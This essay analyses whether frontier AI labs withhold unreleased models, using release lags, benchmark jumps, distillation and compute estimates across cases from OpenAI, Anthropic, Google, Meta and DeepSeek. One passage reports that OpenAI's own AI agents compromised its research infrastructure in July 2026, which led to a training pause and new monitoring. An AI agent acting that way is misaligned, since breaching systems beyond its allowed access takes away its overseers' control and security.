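Fear of distillation could produce the same pattern, and one of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected it to. But the clearest evidence from 2026 is of a lab releasing a strong model with protection. Fable 5's filters look for distillation attempts as well as the dangerous subjects. Outsiders can see such filters at work, at least when they are customers whose requests trigger them. If a rival gets past the filters, withholding the model would have had some value, but the lab will probably know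 this long before the public does.

The remaining motive, private use for research, is the most important for judging hidden progress and the hardest to document. Mythos Preview is the best evidence of what a lab can gain. In March 2026, before the model's test results were public, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even so, its researchers had weeks of help from a model that no rival lab could use.

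Anthropic did not necessarily restrict the model to get this advantage. In the cases above, only Anthropic in 2022 gave private research as a reason for holding a model back, and it meant safety research. But a lab can behave the same way whether it is acting for safety or for advantage. The partners who received Mythos Preview could use it only for cybersecurity, which kept its dangerous abilities away from criminals and also prevented competitors from using it as a research tool.

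One of Fable 5's filters blocks help with building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that spread training across many of them. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up developers whose safeguards may be weaker than its own, but a company that cared only about its lead would want the same filter, so the filter alone doesn't reveal the motive. Still, a lab that stops customers from using a model for AI research presumably thinks the model is good enough at that research to matter.

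Outsiders can see almost no evidence of a lab's private use of a model while it is happening. *When AI builds itself* includes charts that mark the date of "internal access" to Mythos Preview separately from its launch, so readers could compare staff output before and after that access began. But Anthropic published the charts well after the launch.

### What pushes models out

Revenue is the strongest pressure to release. Amodei said that holding back the first Claude was "very commercially expensive" because it let competitors launch first, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Holding a model back has since become more expensive. Field and colleagues quote a startup founder on this expense, who said that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year.

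Competition gives labs a reason to release sooner, because a withheld model loses value as rivals catch up. Within three months of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI chose which test to report, and the result covers one skill, but any lead Anthropic had in that skill was short. A lab that expects rivals to catch up this quickly has little to gain commercially from waiting. It also has less reason to restrict the model, since attackers may soon get similar help elsewhere.

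Leaks make secrecy less useful to labs but do not force them to release a model. Buck says that researchers at the labs sometimes volunteer what look like important trade secrets, and that some companies are good at following rumours about their competitors. But after news of Q* reached the press in November 2023, OpenAI still took ten months to release o1. Leaks may also become rarer if AI systems take over more of the work inside labs, because fewer people would then need to know about a new model.

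### Has competition closed the gap?

Buck and Anders, writing after the Mythos announcement, argue that these pressures have shortened release lags so much that lab staff now learn about new capabilities only slightly earlier than well-informed outsiders. Buck imagined choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with its access to private information, and a crystal ball that shows what outsiders will know some months from now. Buck guessed that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. The median answer from lab employees Buck asked was similar.

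The 2.5 months cover everything an insider learns, so they are not an estimate of the average release lag. Buck and Anders think the most valuable part is knowing how labs train models to behave safely and how their leaders respond to problems, followed by early knowledge of capabilities. They accept that early knowledge of capabilities was once very valuable, as with GPT-4 and o1, but think OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. They add that insiders get surprised too. ChatGPT's success astonished even people who had worked on it, and staff at American labs did not expect the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 to be so good.

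Buck also talks to lab researchers all the time, which is unusual for an outsider. Most members of the public, and probably most regulators, would learn much more from the same job than Buck would.

Acharya and Delaney argue nearly the opposite. They say that labs increasingly withhold models considerably ahead of anything the public can use, and that these models are both an American advantage and a target for thieves. Their main example was the olympiad model. To decide between the two views, it helps to separate how long outsiders wait to *learn* what a model can do from how long they wait to *use* it.

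The 2026 cases mostly support Buck and Anders on how soon outsiders learn what a model can do. Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview 42 days after internal use began, well within 2.5 months. OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 with its limited preview, and in late October the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index while only selected users had access to it. In each case outsiders could read about the model's capability before most of them could try it. The Mythos results came from the model's own developer, though.

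The same cases are less favourable to them if we measure when the public could use the models. The public never got Mythos Preview. It had to wait for Fable 5, which arrived 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview and did not offer the hacking ability that had caused the restriction. That wait is half as long as GPT-4's, but longer than 2.5 months. It is only a rough measure of how long the public waited for similar general abilities, because Fable 5 is a newer model.

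If progress speeds up, a shorter lag can also cover as much progress as a longer one did. At the recent rate of about 14 ECI points a year, a 105-day lag corresponds to four points, nearly the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At twice that rate, it would correspond to eight. Buck and Anders say of their own estimate that two months of private information could be worth far more during very rapid progress.

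Any claim that lags are getting shorter has a bigger problem. Lags usually become known when they end, so the longest recent ones are missing from the record. Suppose a lab finished a model in March 2026 and kept quiet about it for ten months, as long as OpenAI took with o1. The model would come out in January 2027. A table drawn up in early December 2026 would leave it out unless someone with inside access, such as the evaluator METR had at Anthropic that autumn, had reported it. Recent lags would then look short even if labs had not changed their habits. A similar table from December 2022 would have left out the first Claude.

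The competitive argument does not depend on the table, and it is plausible while several labs are close together. Buck and Anders themselves expect it to fail if one lab pulls clearly ahead, for example because its AI systems are speeding up its research. That lab would be under less pressure to release, and its public models would fall further behind its internal ones when outsiders most needed to know how good the internal models were.

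## What else makes a lab's releases slow down?

A lab's releases also slow down when it has nothing ready. A new model may turn out worse than the lab hoped, the lab may be short of chips or busy rebuilding its research teams, or it may deliberately stop some of its training. These causes have different effects on the lab's unreleased capabilities, and they often occur together.

### Disappointing models

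Meta went about a year without a new flagship model. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which it was still training. Meta had already used Behemoth to help train the two smaller models by distillation. It also published scores that put Behemoth ahead of GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and maths tests. Someone who trusted those scores could easily have concluded, as months passed without a release, that Meta was withholding Behemoth.

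The Wall Street Journal gave a different explanation in May 2025, reporting that Meta had postponed Behemoth to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model, that it had done badly in internal tests, and that senior staff were discussing whether to abandon it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" Llama 4's published results "a little bit", and that Mark Zuckerberg had then lost confidence in everyone involved.

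Zuckerberg's response added to the delay. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group spent about nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta had delayed its next model until at least May because it trailed rivals' models. Meta released the model in April as Muse Spark. It was much closer to the leading models than Llama 4 had been, though Meta acknowledged that it was still weak at coding and long tasks.

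Meta's gap between releases therefore began with a poor model and continued through a reorganisation. Lack of money can't explain it, since Meta's capital spending in 2025 was around $70 billion, much of it for data centres. An outsider who concluded in mid-2025 that Meta had stagnated would have been about right. By early 2026 that conclusion would have been out of date, because Meta's unreleased models were improving again, even though the public still had only Llama 4.

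A similar story about OpenAI misled many people in late 2024 into thinking that AI progress was hitting a wall. The Information reported in November that OpenAI's next flagship, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg soon reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. On 20 December The Wall Street Journal added that Orion was behind schedule after at least two large training runs, each of which had problems.

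The reports were largely right about Orion. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks". *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese article by 爱范儿, reports that Altman later told Time magazine that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining research.

But OpenAI was advancing quickly by another route. On the same day as the Journal's report, it announced o3, the reasoning model that succeeded o1. OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions on which no earlier model had passed 2%. o3 built on older work. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the first results to convince OpenAI it could scale up reasoning models came in mid-2023, more than a year before the Orion reports.

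Outsiders could see some of this without a leak, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The Information's own article also described a shift of effort towards reasoning. People who concluded that progress had stalled had mostly judged the whole lab by Orion, which was released as GPT-4.5. The scores on OpenAI's launch page show how misleading that could be. On a high-school maths contest, GPT-4.5 scored about 37%, up from 9% for GPT-4o, while the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87%. A disappointing flagship model is good evidence that one method is giving poorer returns, but weak evidence that a lab pursuing several methods has stagnated.

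### Shortages and changes of plan

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched o1 on several tests. Reuters reported the next month that DeepSeek had planned to release its successor, R2, by early May and was trying to do so sooner. DeepSeek had not released R2 by the end of May.

Press reports gave two main explanations for R2's delay. In June, The Information reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance. It also said that a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips, which the US government had restricted in April, could make it hard for Chinese cloud companies to offer the model. In August, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. Its sources said DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with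 Huawei engineers on site, so it returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept trying to use Huawei's to run the model.

DeepSeek did not confirm either account, and both rely on unnamed sources. Both could be true, since a lab with unreliable chips may well end up with a model its chief executive dislikes. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. So DeepSeek was short of training compute compared with its American rivals, but it is less certain that the failed Huawei runs delayed R2.

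How much was late is also debatable. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an improved R1 that raised its score on a maths contest from 70% to 87.5%. In August it added reasoning to its main line of models with V3.1. Someone waiting for a model named "R2" would have seen a long gap, even though the lab's public models kept getting better. The underlying pretrained model changed more slowly. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and did not release the next generation, V4, until April 2026. One would expect roughly this pattern from a lab with good researchers and too few chips, because post-training improvements generally need less computing power than a much larger pretraining run.

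A lab can also create a shortage in one area by moving resources to another. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI cut back its video app Sora, a partnership with Disney and its Atlas browser in 2026 to free staff and computing for Codex, its coding agent. An outsider counting releases across all of OpenAI's products might have seen a slowdown, even though the lab was putting more into the work most useful for building its next model.

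### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down the service its models used to run code during training, after discovering that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The incident also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses practice tasks, on its latest models intended for deployment.

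OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes what happened to the computing. The shutdown caused a sharp fall in the amount used for reinforcement learning while teams adapted their work to the new restrictions. Most of the Astra-class runs between 20 July and 6 August, measured by their share of chips, were for testing safety and security improvements. ("Astra-class" refers to the generation of the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra.)

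On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy, and restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that a restriction that more than halved their share reduced the total by only about 2%. If Astra-class work had been using 100 units of computing, it lost about 59 and the other models gained about 50. That gain was 17.2% of what the other models had been using, which was therefore about 293 units, so the total fell from 393 to about 384.

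The July shutdown sharply reduced the total amount of reinforcement learning, while the August restrictions mostly led researchers to move their chips to other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the August figures measure what a safety restriction achieves even inside a company that wants it to work. They don't measure how much research OpenAI lost, because an experiment on an older model may teach researchers less than one on Astra, and the figures cover only some of OpenAI's computing for a single week.

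Some effects lasted longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that many Astra workloads could not resume until the company had moved them to more secure systems. Its new monitoring also used computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference (running of models) that it monitored. Extra computing like this slows a lab a little every day without causing a noticeable gap in its releases.

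Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the pause could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release timelines. On 27 August, 爱范儿 said the big labs had started to hide things, noting that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had made a further move with its frontier models since early summer.

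OpenAI released Astra a week later, on 3 September (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). It came 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, sooner than the 67-day average gap between the company's earlier flagships. The pause probably did delay Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the model. But if OpenAI had said nothing, no one could have detected the pause from its release dates, because Astra would have seemed to arrive a little early.

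### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures that would affect release dates in different ways. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents them as first steps towards rules that all frontier labs should follow.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security protecting its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

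Anthropic separately paused general releases over its misuse filters. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

The release pause withholds models, so it tends to widen the gap between what the lab has internally and what the public can use. The pretraining delay tends to narrow that gap because the next internal model arrives later. Customers may notice the release pause within weeks, but they won't notice the pretraining delay until that model would have come out, probably months later. The 14-day wait doesn't necessarily change any release date.

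Even people who had read the announcement could confuse the pretraining delay with the release pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treated them as a single six-week delay to the company's latest model. An outsider who had only the dates would have been much less likely to tell them apart.

The announcement is also hard to verify. Commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. A routine break between training runs wouldn't require moving 100 people, but outsiders can't easily check that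 move either.

### Why a six-week delay may cost only a few days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the pretraining delay would slow Anthropic's progress towards dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the slowdown. Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

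Amodei compares the delay with the lead one lab may have over another, while Lifland asks when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Most of the work that leads to those capabilities continues during the delay. Researchers still test new methods on smaller models, build practice tasks and improve existing models. Anthropic can use what they learn when the training run starts in January, so the model should be better than if the run had started in November.

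annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". It means that progress can partly catch up once training resumes.

The lab does lose the new model's help with research for six weeks, but this may be a small loss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the new model would let researchers work 10% faster than they can with the current one. Over 42 days without it, they would lose about four days of work. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose 42 days of work at their current speed. The effect of a delay therefore depends heavily on how much better the new model is than the current one.

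A 14-day wait can matter more than Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay because it would apply to every new frontier model, including later ones that might speed up research much more, whereas the delay happens once. Lifland reports that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

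In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The delay is shorter than the waits combined because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) dismissed the pledge as far too small. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be needed, in which case the waiting periods alone would total 84 days.

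All these estimates are uncertain. Lifland describes the results for longer waiting periods as medians of wide distributions, and the AI Futures Project's model depends on an assumption about how quickly better AI speeds up research, which is one of the main points in dispute. Whatever the exact figures, a lab can have a long gap between releases and lose little progress if it stops one training run while its research continues. Moving many of its best researchers to other work could set it back much more, without delaying the next release at all if that model is nearly finished.

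### The missing Claude 3.5 Opus

Sometimes a lab never releases a model it had planned, and never announces a delay. In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its medium-sized model, and said it would release a larger one, Claude 3.5 Opus, later that year. In October it released an improved Sonnet and announced the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its website no longer gave a date for Opus. Anthropic never released a model under that name.

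Outsiders reached almost opposite conclusions about 3.5 Opus. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that it had done better than its predecessor in tests, but by less than Anthropic had expected given its size and cost, which made it look like another Orion. In December the research firm SemiAnalysis said that the training had gone well. It said Anthropic had found it more profitable to keep Opus private, using it to generate training data and judge answers for Sonnet, than to pay the high cost of running it for customers. If so, the lack of a release was a sign that Anthropic had a strong private model and was using it to improve its public ones.

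Anthropic gave only partial answers. In November 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the company still planned a Claude 3.5 Opus but gave no date. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, he wrote that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in any way to train 3.5 Sonnet, "contrary to some rumors".

Amodei's denial directly contradicts the most interesting part of SemiAnalysis's account, and he was in a position to know. Anthropic had released two versions of 3.5 Sonnet by then, and he did not limit the denial to one, so the natural reading is that it covered both. It could possibly have covered only the June version, because his essay dated the training to nine to twelve months earlier, which fits that version better than the October one.

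The denial doesn't establish whether Anthropic finished training 3.5 Opus or how good the model was. A model can disappoint its makers and also cost too much to sell, so Bloomberg's account and SemiAnalysis's claim about running costs could both be true. Anthropic released its next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The release showed that the company had not given up on large models, but it didn't show what had happened to the promised 3.5 Opus.

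## Which signs separate a withheld model from a stalled lab?

The dispute over Claude 3.5 Opus was hard to settle because outsiders had little evidence beyond a missing release. They often have more evidence than that. During a pause, they can watch how quickly the lab responds to rivals, what results it publishes, how its small models are doing and how much computing power it seems to have. When the lab starts releasing again, they can measure how much better its new model is.

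| Sign | If the lab is withholding a strong model | If the lab has stalled | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump when releases resume | At or above the trend | Well below the trend | A lab that was behind may catch up quickly |
| Reply to a rival's launch | A strong model within days | A minor update, or nothing for months | Launches can coincide by chance |
| Results from unreleased models | Beyond what its public models can do | None, or scores that nobody can check | Heavy spending can make up for a weaker model |
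| Small models | Match or pass the public flagship | Level off below it | The public flagship may have taught them |
| Estimated training compute | More than the public models account for | Possibly the same | Estimates can be several times too high |

### The size of the jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a lab that keeps pace should improve by about 7 points after six months without a release. At that rate, a 3-point gain would be less than three months of progress, and a 12-point gain would be more than ten months.

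OpenAI's flagships show roughly how far a single jump can stray from the trend. GPT-5.1 fell about four points short of it, but GPT-5.2 gained nearly four points a month later. A jump of 3 after six months would also fall four points short, so it would be weak evidence of stagnation on its own, but a second small jump would be much stronger evidence. A jump of 12 would beat the trend by five points, and none of OpenAI's five jumps between August 2025 and July 2026 came close to that.

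Suppose, for example, that jumps after six months average 2 points at stalled labs and 7 at labs that keep progressing, with a standard deviation of 3 in both cases. A 3-point jump is then about twice as likely from a stalled lab as from a progressing one, while a 12-point jump is about 65 times as likely from a progressing lab.

Even a jump of 12 doesn't show that the lab was withholding a model. A lab that kept improving its models but couldn't get enough chips to serve them would produce the same jump. And a lab that was withholding a model may produce only a small jump if it releases the one it shelved six months ago and keeps its newer one private.

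A large jump can also follow a real stall. Meta went a year without a flagship before releasing Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's data, within two points of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lab that is behind can often improve faster than the leaders because others have already shown what works.

The most discussed jump of 2026 came without a long gap between releases. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 61 days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it only to selected partners. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own version of the index. The company's models had been gaining 14 to 16 points a year, so a gain of that size would normally have taken six or seven months.

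In the model's system card, Anthropic fitted a trend line to its progress that bends at Opus 4.6. The line's slope rises there from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.3 times. But the slope after the bend depends almost entirely on one model, and when Anthropic moved the bend back to the previous Opus, the ratio fell to 1.9.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, a lab catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. A lab can make a jump like that once by spending more, but it can't keep multiplying its spending by five every two months.

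The benchmarks are another reason for caution. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method but uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders cannot reproduce the scores. Todd's best guess is that the benchmarks lean towards coding and long tasks, where Mythos was especially strong. The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos and that a different reasonable selection could have made it look better or worse.

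Todd also reports that outsiders had put Mythos at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which would be on trend. This is less independent than it sounds, because they got the number by converting Anthropic's own scores. It also leaves much of the jump in place. Opus 4.6 has 155.3 on that scale, so Mythos would still have gained more than five points in two months, when the trend predicts about two. (Todd had heard that 161 was slightly too high.)

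Later results were mixed. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, scored only about one point above Anthropic's old trend, though it was a smaller model. In November, dprkay redrew a graph of Anthropic's scores, which by then included later models, and fitted a jump at Mythos followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2026). Anthropic might simply have got the same benefit from reasoning models later.

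These objections mostly concern whether AI progress is speeding up. They matter less to someone who only wants to know whether Anthropic had a much stronger model than the public did, because a larger model is still a stronger one. The jump was good evidence that it did, but Anthropic had already announced the model by the time anyone could measure the jump.

The trend can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Against the slower trend before 2024, a jump of 7 points in six months would have looked like a breakthrough.

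In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review of public models for the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that jumps are also getting harder to measure. According to Anthropic, METR could only conclude that Mythos Preview could complete tasks "at least" 16 hours long, because METR was running out of long enough tasks.

The index's formula shows why easy tests are a problem. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 160 should score 88%, a model at 170 should score 98%, and a model at 180 should score 99.8%. Going from 160 to 170 adds ten percentage points, but going from 170 to 180 adds less than two, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the method can detect rapid accelerations, but it needs benchmarks that are still difficult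 for the newest models.

### Surprise launches and quick replies

Training a leading model takes longer than a few days, so a lab that releases a strong one within days of a rival's launch must have already had it finished or nearly finished. A stalled lab could respond that quickly only with something minor.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch AI's scores for the two models are less than a point apart, so if either lab was responding to the other, it did not do so with a much weaker model. But the shared date is poor evidence of a response. Epoch AI's data include at least seven models that five companies released that month. If each company had picked working days at random, the chance that at least two of the seven models shared a date would have been nearly 70%, and the chance that OpenAI's model shared a date with either of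 Anthropic's two would have been 10%.

Even a launch deliberately timed to answer a rival is weak evidence of how long the lab had the model. Labs spend weeks testing a model and preparing its launch, so a lab could respond by moving the date forward a few days. A launch would be good evidence of a long-withheld model only if it came before the lab could plausibly have finished its normal preparations.

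Surprise is a less reliable sign than a quick reply because it depends on who was paying attention. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day. Yet DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning method behind R1 in February 2024. In November it released a preview, R1-Lite, on its chat website and compared it with OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek then wrote in its V3 technical report, published in late December, that it had used an R1-series model to improve the reasoning of V3, its flagship. Anyone who read that report knew DeepSeek had such a model more than three weeks before R1's release.

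DeepSeek had shown the public an early version of R1 two months before the release, so R1 doesn't fit the idea of a lab suddenly revealing a long-hidden model. Most investors hadn't noticed the early version or hadn't thought it important.

Google's releases in autumn 2026 are a better example of a lab with several models ready at once. Gemini 4 Neon came out on 18 November and was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon three weeks earlier, about two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis's index, which uses a different scale from Epoch AI's.

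Google could not have pretrained Carbon in those two weeks, so it must already have been developing Carbon when it launched Argon. We can't tell from the dates whether Carbon was a separate, larger model or the same underlying model with more post-training. Either way, a stalled lab would be unlikely to make such a gain so quickly. A stalled lab could still release four minor variations in seven weeks, so the number of releases means little without the scores.

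What counts as a release also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, complained that the public could not use Carbon when Google announced it. An outsider counting only models that anyone could use would have recorded a slower pace that October, even though Google had just shown it had something better.

### Results from models the public cannot use

The most direct evidence of a strong unreleased model is a result it has produced. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system and an internal model. OpenAI described that model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026).

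The dates make this case especially informative. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It set its internal model to work on all the open ones because of these rumours and a "step change" in the model's performance. The agents finished the proof on 5 September, after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check.

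OpenAI had released Astra, its best public model, on 3 September, while the agents were still working. By then the company was using a better model. Nobody could have learned this from the release dates, because Astra came out slightly ahead of OpenAI's usual schedule.

A computer-checked proof is much better evidence than a lab's self-reported benchmark score. Meta published impressive scores for Behemoth but never released it. Anyone can check OpenAI's proof, and a lab with a weak model could not fake it. But the proof cannot show which model produced it, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI about that.

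It is also hard to tell how much of the achievement to credit to the model. ClawBeat reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once and estimated the computing cost in the millions of dollars. A public model with the same budget might have achieved part of the result. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their Codex sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says the company did not answer the question about training. If their ideas reached the model, the proof would be weaker evidence of the model's own ability.

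Labs also choose which results to publish. OpenAI tried several famous problems and announced the success. A result like this shows that the model can do at least some very hard mathematics, but it doesn't show how good the model is at other work, such as running a long software project.

A lab can reduce this ambiguity by publishing a general score for models it hasn't released. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published scores for three such models. The scores in the table are on Anthropic's own version of the index and come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure.

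| Month in 2026 | Public Claude model | Unreleased Claude model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1: 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Anthropic released three strong models in these four months, but the gap between its internal and public models still grew from about one point to about seven. Between August and November, the public models' scores rose by 4.8 points, while the unreleased models' scores rose by 10.5. Someone applying the jump test to the public models would have correctly concluded that Anthropic had not stalled, but would have missed more than half of its progress.

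The September model scored higher than Fable 5.2, which was still Anthropic's strongest public model in early December. Anthropic may have been withholding it, but it may also have been unfinished, too expensive to run or still in safety testing. Withholding is a more plausible explanation for the last model in the table, because on 30 November Amodei announced both the pretraining delay and a pause in general releases of new frontier models.

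### Small models that catch up with the flagship

If a lab's small models keep improving while its flagship doesn't, the lab may be distilling them from an unreleased model. A distilled model usually remains somewhat weaker than its teacher, so a small model that clearly outperforms the lab's best public model hints at an unreleased teacher. At a stalled lab, the small models would probably approach the flagship's performance and then level off.

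Google's models in the first half of 2026 followed part of this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, scored 156.6 on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's line of smaller and cheaper models, came out in May and scored 156.3, more than five points above the Flash model released the previous December.

An outsider could try to estimate the hidden teacher's score from the gaps between large and small models released in the same generation. The small model trailed by 2.5 points for Gemini 3, 4.4 for GPT-5 and 7.4 for GPT-5.4. If Gemini 3.5 Flash had a larger unreleased counterpart with a similar lead, that model would have scored between about 159 and 164. The best public models in May scored about 159.

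But Gemini 3.5 Flash did not score higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google could have used that public model as its teacher. Google may also have improved Flash through better post-training, without a stronger teacher. The hidden model would probably have scored 159 to 164 if it existed, but that estimate is only weak evidence that it did. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each of these scores is about ten points wide. Much of that error is probably common to all the models, since the ranges are skewed in the same direction, but a difference of 0.3 points is still meaningless.

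Labs sometimes name the teacher model they distilled from. DeepSeek named R1 in V3's technical report, and R1 turned out to be as good as that suggested, but Behemoth, which Meta named as a teacher, was a disappointment. Evidence of distillation can therefore show that a larger model exists without showing that it is good enough to release.

When a lab says nothing about a model, outsiders can reach very different conclusions about it. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of AI models from public clues, suggested that Claude Opus 4.8 might be partly distilled from the Mythos 5 base model. Another LessWrong comment, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, proposes that Anthropic built it on the same base as Opus 4.0, which was about a year old. In the first case, Opus 4.8 would owe some of its ability to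 a much larger model. In the second, it would show how much a lab can gain from post-training alone.

### Outside estimates of training compute

Some outsiders estimate how much computing power a lab has and how much its public models took to train. If a lot is left over, the lab may have used it to train an unreleased model. But a stalled lab may have just as many chips, so spare computing power shows only that the lab could have trained a larger model.

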